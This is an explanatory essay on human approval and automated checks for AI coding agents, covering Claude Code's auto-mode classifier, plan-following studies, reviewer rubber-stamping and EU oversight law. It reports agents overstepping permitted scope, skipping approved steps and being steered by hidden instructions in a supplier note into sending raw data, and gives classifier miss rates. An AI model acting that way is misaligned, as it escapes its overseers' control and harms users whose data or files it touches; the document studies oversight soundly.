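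The same command can also be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on a settings file, which in one project makes it delete the source code too. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment, gives a second model a report of what changed, and keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. But it can only undo changes inside the sealed environment, so it couldn't take back a refund or an email.

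**Batching** approvals can save time. If the employee needs a minute to recall the refund job after each interruption and 30 seconds to check each refund, checking 14 refunds separately takes 21 minutes, while checking them in one batch takes eight. The agent must be able to wait for the answers or carry on without them. Batches suit similar items that don't depend on one another. They are risky when one click approves everything, as it did for the coordinators in AtomicOrchid.

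**Limits in advance.** A person can also approve a type of action once and let later actions of that type run without asking again. AWS points out that this moves the judgement to when the person grants the permission. AWS advises tying each permission to a specific command or resource, making it easy to withdraw, and never approving a whole type of operation without limits. Many Claude Code users have done the opposite by allowing it to run any program in a language such as Python.

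The best evidence for stating limits comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks each, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests left out something important, such as whose files the agent could delete. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes outside the permitted scope. The researchers then added to each request a sentence naming the permitted owner, environment and part of the software. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an action outside the scope. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

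These sentences were unusually good because the researchers wrote them from the answer key. A real user has to think of the restriction first, which is the same difficulty as remembering that invoices depend on email addresses. Still, writing one sentence about whose files the agent may delete is much quicker than reviewing every deletion.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these methods. It first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets most reads and most edits inside the project go ahead. Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges most of the remaining actions.

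The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

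By default, the classifier blocks actions such as:

- releasing software to live systems or changing the structure of live databases
- mass deletion of cloud storage
- sending sensitive data to outsiders
- permanently destroying files that existed before the session
- merging code that no person has approved.

Users can add limits in conversation. If a developer tells the agent not to push code, Anthropic says the classifier will block pushes until she lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops her message, which makes a written rule safer. To allow a blocked action, she must name the specific target, and her approval normally covers only one action.

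When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code shows the person a normal permission prompt. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes.

This threshold is good at catching an agent that keeps trying something forbidden, or a classifier that lacks context about the user's systems. But it doesn't measure how much a decision matters, because three harmless actions that the classifier wrongly blocks will reach her and one dangerous action that it misses won't.

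### From preview to default

Auto mode started as an optional preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between frequent prompts and no checks. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the default on those three plans on 26 August, and on every plan by 12 November. Unattended scripts still start in Manual mode, as do organisations using the settings for US health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

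Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command when working on live systems. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

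An engineer who switches modes by hand has to notice that the work has become risky before the agent acts. A rule that always prompts before a release doesn't depend on anyone remembering to switch, and it still applies in auto mode.

### What the flagged sessions can show

Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious unintended harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored the harm from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), and also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages count harm of 7 or more, but Anthropic reports that auto mode did better at every severity level it tested.

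Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so the people who turned it on may have differed from the rest in their skill or their projects.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 100 in manual mode and 250 in auto mode. Then 6.3% and 2.4% would both mean about six sessions with serious harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the difference in the rate of serious harm across all sessions could be larger or smaller than it looks.

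"Unintended" actions are also hard to identify in a manual session, because the user may have approved them. If the model didn't count a click on "approve" as a request, some of the harm may have come from actions that the user understood and wanted. But sessions in auto mode may contain more work, which gives the agent more chances to do damage and would make auto mode's lower rate more impressive. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

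The comparison therefore can't tell a company how much harm it would avoid by switching to auto mode.

### Consent or exception?

Auto mode moves most decisions from management by consent, where the machine waits for approval, towards management by exception, where it acts unless somebody stops it. Researchers compared the two in the 2000s by having each operator supervise several simulated drones. The drones were far less capable than today's agents, but the operators faced the same choice between too many requests and too little involvement.

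*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews early experiments by Ruff and colleagues, from 2002 and 2004, in which people controlled up to four vehicles. Consent produced the best performance, the best situation awareness and the most trust. But Cummings and colleagues warn that consent can overwhelm operators, since they have to approve every decision, and note that exception had improved performance in scheduling tasks.

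Operators could also rubber-stamp proposals that needed their consent. The review describes a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators got used to accepting the drones' usually correct proposals and attacked more things that weren't targets.

Management by exception, where the system acts unless a person vetoes it, fails worse when the machine is wrong and time is short. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision, their displays were confusing, and they had too little training. A longer veto period might not have helped much if the displays were wrong.

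*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) is a more recent comparison of consent and veto. Forty-one people each supervised four simulated drones that labelled soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. Under consent, people had to confirm each label. Under veto, the drones filed the labels themselves, and people could change them afterwards. Accuracy was almost identical (89.1% with consent and 88.5% with veto), and so was workload.

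But people corrected fewer of the drones' wrong labels in the veto version. Each mission contained only two wrong labels, so overall accuracy would barely change even if people caught far fewer of them. The researchers don't report a significance test for this difference. Still, average results can hide a failure to catch rare mistakes, which is the main purpose of approval.

Management by exception also leaves people unsure when to step in. In Dekker and Woods's 1999 air traffic study, *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked through imagined incidents in a future system where aircraft chose their own routes. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, when there was little evidence of trouble, but if they waited, they had to take over while the situation was getting worse. Software that flags problems doesn't remove this dilemma, because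 someone still has to set the threshold for raising the alarm, and Dekker and Woods found that the alarm usually comes too early or too late. Auto mode's three-block rule is one such threshold.

They also distinguish between something going wrong and somebody handling it badly. In the refund example, the payment service's slow reply is an ordinary fault. The person needs to know that the agent responded by sending the money again without checking.

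Most plans can wait for an answer, so requiring consent works better for plans than for vehicles, as long as there are few enough plans to read. A short period to cancel makes more sense for small actions that are easy to correct.

### Should software replace the reviewer?

Automated checks are most justified for permission prompts. The check stopped far more of the commands Anthropic planted than people did, and it leaves developers more time to read plans. Developers who currently approve every prompt unread lose very little by letting the check decide instead.

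Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, and presents this as a sign that auto mode is useful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gusto could see blocks in about that many sessions even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong block.

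The main argument against replacing human approval with an automated check is that the check often can't determine what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

Yang and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. With the original, incomplete requests, Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions outside the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. Claude Code's check blocked 46% of the forbidden actions but also 37% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Using stronger models didn't reliably help, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them appeared nowhere in the request or in what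 the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules and reran the checks on the same actions, the checks approved only 8% to 26% of the forbidden ones and blocked fewer permitted ones.

The researchers chose tasks with ambiguous requests, so these rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. But the rates help explain why a check that stops 89% of clearly dangerous commands can still do badly on these tasks. Almost anyone who knows the language can see that a command to wipe a database is dangerous, but a command that deletes a colleague's old files looks just like one that deletes the user's own.

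A person who reads carefully and knows who owns the files can still do better than the automated check. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few people do that for long, so most developers are realistically choosing between an automated check and a person who barely looks at what they approve.

Replacing plan approval with an automated check is harder to justify, because reviewing a plan gives the user a chance to state the limits that the check needs, such as whose files the agent may delete or how much money it may refund. Nobody has shown that software can supply those limits when the user leaves them out.

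## Does the agent carry out the plan that was approved?

The limits that a reviewer writes into a plan help only if the agent follows them. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about an agent that explained the requirements correctly and then left some of them out of the code. In many coding agents, nothing prevents this. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in an agent's instructions as advisory, because the software that runs the agent doesn't enforce it. The model picks each action based on everything in its context, including error messages and file contents added since the work began.

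### What a plan leaves open

An agent can also follow a plan exactly and still do something the reviewer didn't want. One line of the shop's plan is "send a confirmation message". The developer may assume that the message will go to the customer's old address, so that the owner of a stolen account learns about the change. If the agent sends it to the new address instead, only the thief will see it, even though the agent has followed the line she approved.

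A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of a plan to travel from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write code for exactly that journey, even though the developer wanted the length of the break to be adjustable.

Clearer instructions can greatly reduce how often an agent goes beyond what it was permitted to do. In an experiment reported in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent chose people from a contact list and emailed them while six successive messages put it under pressure. It contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions specified the purpose of the emails, and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague.

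Circumstances can change after approval too. A colleague may add code that relies on the email address, or a manager may withdraw the agent's permission to change customer records. *DelegateEval* (2026) recommends checking an action against the rules in force when the agent submits it, even if it was permitted when the agent proposed it. After an interruption, the system should check current permissions again instead of replaying the old actions. Some choices also don't exist yet when the plan is made, like the itinerary that spoiled a sound plan for a trip to Japan.

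### 16,991 runs of a four-step plan

Liu and colleagues measured how closely agents followed plans in 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers also tried removing a phase, adding phases, changing the order, repeating the plan every five steps, and giving no plan. They ran each version with four models on 500 bugs, and did fewer runs on harder bugs.

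The study used the same plan for every bug, and nobody approved it. The study therefore shows how agents treat general instructions, which may differ from how they treat a specific plan they have promised a reviewer they will follow.

The compliance score runs from 0 to 1 and is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a number that falls when the agent does kinds of work outside the plan. An agent that finds the code and patches it without testing has completed two of the four phases in the right order, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

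| Model | Bugs fixed with the standard plan | Average compliance when it fixed the bug | Average compliance when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

All four models departed from the plan, but some departures were sensible. Devstral-small did nearly every phase in order, and its compliance score dropped mainly because it also ran the project's existing tests, a useful step that the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. For the other three models, higher compliance was correlated with success, but the correlation was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1.

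All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, although the drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Part of the evidence is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek-R1 often started writing its commands in the wrong format when a phase was missing, and so couldn't run them. But GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. If that carries over to approved plans, a reviewer who overlooks a missing check may make the agent less likely to do the check on its own.

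Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. This remedy is attractive because it requires no extra work from the reviewer.

In other work with models of this generation, agents often depart from the plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found that agents drifted in 86% of ordinary runs on one set of bugs and 78% on another. But in the successful runs it examined for compliance, the work outside the plan appeared productive.

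Today's agents are much better at long jobs, but they can keep to the goal and still leave a good deal undone. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had four recent models build browser games from an empty folder, which typically took 2.6 to 7.9 hours per game. The agents first wrote a blueprint and then worked from it. They rarely lost track of the goal, but the best model scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of the required functions.

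### What became of 32 approved plans

The Waypoint study offers more direct evidence because people had reviewed its plans. After the 16 developers accepted their 32 plans for the bookmark manager, Felder and colleagues gave each plan to the model that had written it and let the model work without human help.

Every result passed the tests of required behaviour, including one from an agent that stopped after the server-side work and built none of the planned web and mobile changes. The tests didn't examine the screens that users see.

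The researchers therefore traced 51 of the reviewers' requests that had made it into the accepted plans. These requests concerned the software's behaviour, how to build it, or tests and other evidence. For each one, the researchers looked at the files the agent had changed, its recorded actions and the test results. They counted a request as not kept if the agent had met it only in part and so missed its purpose. Each researcher judged the cases separately, and then they settled disagreements by discussion.

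The agents kept 42 of the 51 commitments. They kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. Six of the seven failures with plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. One developer had asked for the plan to include the full text of the task, so that the agent could compare its finished work with every requirement. The accepted plan included this comparison, but the agent never made it.

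The two failures with Waypoint were different. In one, the agent wrote the server code for restoring a deleted bookmark but not the user interface for it. In the other, it ordered a list using a method the plan had explicitly ruled out.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that agents follow Waypoint plans more closely. The reviewers asked for different things with each tool, and the 51 commitments came from only 18 planning sessions, so one careless run could account for several failures. The researchers were also judging their own tool. Waypoint could still plausibly have an advantage, because its instructions require the agent to prove each step before moving on.

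The count also leaves out lines the agents wrote and the reviewers merely accepted. Even for the commitments it covers, a high rate can mean that many plans are not carried out in full. If an agent keeps each commitment 94% of the time, as with Waypoint, and the failures are independent, it has only a 54% chance of keeping all the commitments in a plan with ten.

### When can the plan stand in for the code?

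Some developers read the plan instead of the finished code. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees looks at the plan and objects to anything he or she dislikes, but says, "I don't care what it does in between." The plan is shorter than the code and in plainer language, and someone who helped write it already understands it. But anyone who relied on the plan of the agent that stopped early would wrongly believe the mobile app had a trash folder.

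Somebody would notice that mistake as soon as they opened the app. A skipped test is harder to notice, because the software looks the same without it. A developer who wants to rely on the plan should therefore check first that the promised tests exist and have run.

Reading only the plan is reasonable when a failure would be obvious and easy to undo, which isn't the case for changes to the shop's customer table. It is safer to use the plan to decide which code to inspect. The practitioner who told Felder and colleagues about barely reviewing finished code still used the plan to find the core parts worth inspecting.

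### Tests for each step

Waypoint attaches a test to each step, which gives the reviewer stronger evidence than the agent's own account. All 16 Waypoint implementations added tests, with an average of 7.6, compared with 13 of the 16 plan-mode implementations, with an average of 3.3. Waypoint also took longer (21.7 minutes against 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 against $3.29).

The Waypoint plans contained 210 pass-or-fail conditions. The agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence. The other 49 needed human judgement, and nobody judged them because the experiment had no reviewer at that stage. In a real project, the developer would have to judge about three conditions per plan.

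An agent that writes its own tests may test the wrong thing. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted 500 changes in software projects that altered documented behaviour but still passed every existing test. In one example, a program that should have counted only exact matches also counted answers with a similar meaning. The researchers asked eight AI models to find the changes, and none scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of three measures, even with a tool that organised the evidence.

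*LoopsBench* (2026) found that agents write few tests during long jobs, so a later edit can break an earlier feature without any test failing.

Settling tests before the work starts can make them more independent. Bai and colleagues had a separate agent write the acceptance criteria before any game existed. At the shop, the developer could require the plan to include a test that opens an old invoice after an address change.

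### A record of departures

Tests show whether particular results are right, but to find where the agent departed from the plan, the reviewer needs a record of each commitment, with either evidence that the agent kept it or a note that it didn't. Felder and colleagues add that the record should separate the agent's account of its own work from an independent check.

The record should cover more than completed actions. In the version of the email experiment with three messages of pressure, the agent contacted people outside the permitted group in only 2 of 15 runs, but in all 15 it made at least one search that dropped a restriction on whom it could contact. Someone who saw only the emails would have thought 13 runs were fine.

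A full log of searches and edits would overwhelm the reviewer, so the record should list only the departures from the plan and leave the rest in the log. Software can find some of these departures by comparing the files that changed with the parts of the system named in the plan. The record should start with the reviewer's own requests, since she has already decided that they matter.

### Which changes need a new approval?

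Reading a record afterwards can't prevent harm, so the agent should stop and ask again when something important changes. Felder and colleagues recommend renewed approval when a plan's scope, its assumptions or the evidence for them change. It is hard to decide how big a change must be before the agent has to ask again.

The strictest rule requires approval for any change. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a confirmation covers one exact action and permits it once. That rule would have stopped the shop's agent from sending the same refund twice. Applying it to every edit in a software project would bring back the permission prompts that people approve without reading.

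*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a looser rule, in which a new action needs no new approval if it stays within the scope of the user's earlier decision. The scope can be the work described rather than a list of files. In an example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent edits a third file and remains within the plan because the planned change affects that file. The approval would not cover editing a file outside the plan or saving the changes to the project's shared history, even if the extra change is small or helpful, or the agent reports it afterwards.

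The source of a change shouldn't matter either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls a change material if it alters what the agent has authority to do, whether it began in the agent or in its surroundings. For plan approval, that definition is a little narrow, because a reviewer also cares about results. A workable version would count a change as material if it does any of the following:

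- gives the agent access or powers that the reviewer didn't grant
- has effects that are hard to undo and that the plan didn't disclose
- drops or contradicts something the reviewer asked for
- shows that an assumption behind the approval was false.

Everything else would go into the record. For the shop, the rule might work like this:

| What happens during the work | New approval? |
|---|---|
| The agent edits a second file that belongs to the same form | No |
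| It writes the tests before the form instead of after | No |
| It discovers that invoices depend on the email address | Yes, an assumption was false |
| It can't get the invoice test to pass and wants to remove it | Yes, the developer asked for that test |
| It needs to change live customer records instead of a test copy | Yes, this is new access and may be hard to undo |

The threshold greatly affects workload. The reviewer with eight agents receives 24 plans an hour and has 2.5 minutes for each. If every plan led to one further request, she would have 48 decisions an hour and 75 seconds for each. If only one plan in ten did, she would have about 26 decisions and nearly 2 minutes 20 seconds for each.

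Setting limits in advance would reduce the number further, as it did for the refunds. For example, she could tell the agent to update anything else that uses the address but ask before touching payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also suggests approving a limited period of exploration first, so the agent discovers more surprises before it presents a plan. When a new request is unavoidable, it should show only what has changed, what further access the agent is requesting and whether a less intrusive option exists.

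A rule about false assumptions works only if the agent notices them. The shop's agent never opened the billing code, so it would have nothing to report.

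## How can an organisation tell whether an approval was a real check?

When the shop's developer approves a plan, the software logs her name, the time and her decision. The entry is the same whether she spent ten minutes checking the billing code or clicked while talking to a colleague. Her approval rate doesn't show whether she checked either, since careful and careless reviewers can approve the same share of plans. Organisations can collect several other signals, but those that take the least effort to collect are also the easiest to fake.

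### Time to decision

The time between opening a plan and approving it is the longest the reviewer can have spent reading it, so someone who approves a 600-word plan after four seconds can't have read it all. But a quick reviewer may already know whether the plan is good, like the AtomicOrchid coordinator who approved one in two seconds after watching the players for more than a minute.

A long review time proves even less, because a plan can be open while nobody is reading it. In a study of GitHub reviews, Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

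The design of the screen also affects the time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step.

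| What the screen showed | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55% | 92% |
| The exact action | 23.4 seconds | 43% | 90% |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 33.2 seconds | 24% | 86% |

People took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests as they got more information. With the last screen, however, they were faster than with the log and still approved fewer unsafe requests. That difference in unsafe approvals could be chance, but a manager who judged care by review time would have chosen the log. A reviewer who knows that her manager tracks review time can also leave the plan open for longer.

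### Edits and rejections

An edit is some evidence that the reviewer formed her own view, but it doesn't show that the view was right, as the example of the players sent towards the radioactive cloud illustrates. The edit rate also falls when the agent improves, and a reviewer can raise it just by rewording a sentence.

An organisation can count unchanged approvals separately from edits. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) counted an agent's finding as usable if two reviewers each accepted or edited it, but also reported how often they accepted findings unchanged, since every edit is a correction. That study evaluated the agent, but an organisation evaluating its reviewers could also separate edits that change what the agent will do from edits that only change the wording.

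Rejections show that a reviewer is willing to say no, but not that she reads the plans. If her manager expects her to reject 5% of them, she can meet that target by sending back every twentieth one unread. Someone who rejects everything never approves an unsafe request, so Hossain and colleagues also measured the share of legitimate requests that people approved. That share fell slightly as the screens improved, so some of the extra caution was applied to harmless requests.

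*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreeing with an AI system as well as for disagreeing. Somebody else can test a reason like "I checked that invoices don't use this field", but not one like "Looks good". However, a reviewer in a hurry can ask a chatbot to write a more convincing reason without checking the plan.

### Opened evidence

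Software can record whether a reviewer opened the files and sources behind a plan. In the study of impact summaries, reviewers had to open each finding's source before recording a decision. A company could likewise disable the approve button until the reviewer has opened the files behind the riskiest assumptions.

The absence of this signal is more useful than its presence. If a plan depends on an unfamiliar part of the system and the reviewer opened nothing, she probably took the agent's word for it. If she did open the file, she may have read it carefully or closed it at once. She can also satisfy the rule with a few clicks, much as the operators Bainbridge described could write down numbers without noticing them. The shop's plan never mentioned invoices, so it would not have pointed her to a billing file.

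### A second look at a sample

A second person can review a sample of the approved plans. This comes closer to measuring judgement, but it takes as much time as a careful first review. Yu and colleagues suggest choosing the sample partly by "streak audits", which flag long runs of approvals by one reviewer. They also suggest rotating reviewers and showing each one how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects found later. A long run of approvals is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because a good agent will produce long runs for every reviewer.

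A small sample of approved plans often contains no seriously flawed ones. If 2% of plans are seriously flawed and the first reviewer catches half of those, about 1% of the plans she approves are seriously flawed. A sample of 50 approved plans then has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. The second reviewer may also miss it, particularly if she knows a respected colleague approved the plan. Hiding the first decision and mixing in some rejected plans would make this less likely.

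### Planting flaws

The most direct test is to give reviewers harmless proposals with planted flaws and count how many they stop. The software must block each planted action before it takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way.

A reviewer's score is a poor estimate of her true catch rate until she has seen many planted flaws. Suppose she stops 3 of 20, a catch rate of 15%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true catch rates that fit this result, runs from 3% to 38%. The lower end is the rate at which she would have a 2.5% chance of stopping three or more, and the upper end is the rate at which she would have a 2.5% chance of stopping three or fewer.

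| Planted flaws stopped | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

With 20 tests, it is hard to tell a poor reviewer from a fair one. A reviewer who catches 30% of flaws on average will catch three or fewer of the 20 about one time in nine, and one who averages only 5% will catch three or more about one time in 13. With 100 tests each, catch rates as far apart as 15% and 30% would be unlikely to arise by chance.

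If a reviewer sees five plans a day and one in 20 is a deliberately flawed test plan, she gets a test every four working days. At that rate, 20 tests take about four months and 100 take more than a year and a half, by which time the agent will have changed. More frequent tests would give a quicker but less realistic result. Even at one in 20, the tests raise the share of flawed plans she sees from 2% to about 7%. That may keep her alert, which is useful, but her score will then overstate how well she reviews when she isn't being tested.

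Pooling the results is more practical. If ten reviewers have 20 tests each and stop 30 of the 200, the interval is about 10% to 21%, or somewhat wider because some reviewers are better than others. This is enough to show that the company's review process misses most planted flaws, but it isn't enough to tell which reviewers, if any, are to blame.

The choice of flaws also affects the score. With the full log, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 25% of the unsafe requests that were visibly wrong, but 36% of those that were wrong only because of an earlier step. A test of obvious flaws would therefore make reviewers look better at catching flaws than they are. Reviewers can also game the test by warning each other about planted plans or learning to recognise their style. The organisation also has to count how many sound plans each reviewer rejects.

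### More autonomous than the paperwork

In a working draft from autumn 2026, researchers proposed using these signals to decide how autonomous an agent really is. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want banks to write a profile of each agent they use. The profile makes a claim that tests can disprove, namely that the agent works reliably with a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The levels of autonomy are:

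| Tier | What the agent does | Who steps in when it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | The person, once the agent asks |
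| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The software, by moving to a tested safe state |

Hsu and colleagues argue that software settings alone can't establish that an agent is T2. Under their classification, a loan agent that pauses for approval before each change to the bank's records would be T3 if the logs show that people consistently approve by reflex, whatever its documentation says. A bank whose rules require human approval would then be breaking them, even if it hadn't changed any settings.

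To support a claim of T2, the bank should keep evidence of:

- how long approvals take
- how often reviewers edit and reject proposals
- whether the screen shows exactly what the action will affect and what the consequences will be
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- how many planted errors reviewers catch, which the draft calls "habituation testing".

The third item is about the bank rather than the reviewer. It is a sensible addition because nobody can properly check an action that the screen doesn't identify. Outside assessors would need this evidence too, since only logs of the agent in actual use can show whether people are reviewing its proposals.

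Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds. They say it is still an open question which log patterns indicate careful review, and whether tests with planted errors predict how people will handle unusual cases in real work. Until someone answers these questions, a bank could wrongly downgrade an agent that seldom makes mistakes, because the agent's reviewers would rightly approve nearly everything and might do so quickly.

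Reclassifying the agent from T2 to T3 may also be too generous. A T3 agent recognises when it needs help and asks for it. An agent built to wait for approval at every step may have no triggers for doing this, so once the approvals become a formality, neither the agent nor the person is checking for problems. Its autonomy is then closer to T4, but it lacks T4's tested safe state. Hsu and colleagues observe that a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

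### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that assesses loan applicants could well be covered, but the shop's coding agent probably isn't.

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

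- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produced
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

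Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

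The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If each reviewer is tested with one planted flaw every four working days, six months of logs would cover only about 30 tests per reviewer.

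None of this sets a minimum catch rate. People can know about automation bias and still have it, even if a provider could argue that an on-screen warning makes them aware of it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, covering items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an organisation could meet every item without its overseers catching anything. Or the auditor can test whether overseers actually detect and correct bad outputs, which takes time and expertise and may have to be repeated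 for each setting. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

Those standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts will have to determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. For example, a bank buying an agent could ask for the results of tests with planted flaws.

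### Who is to blame for a hasty approval?

Suppose the developer approves the email change after two minutes, and customers lose their invoices. It seems natural to blame her, because she had the last chance to stop the plan and her colleagues relied on her approval. Reviewers also have less reason to be careful if they aren't held responsible for what they approve.

But it is unfair to blame someone for failing to do what her job made impossible. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Of these, the developer controls only her ability to identify errors, and only in part, because somebody else chose the approval screen, the number of agents and the deadline.

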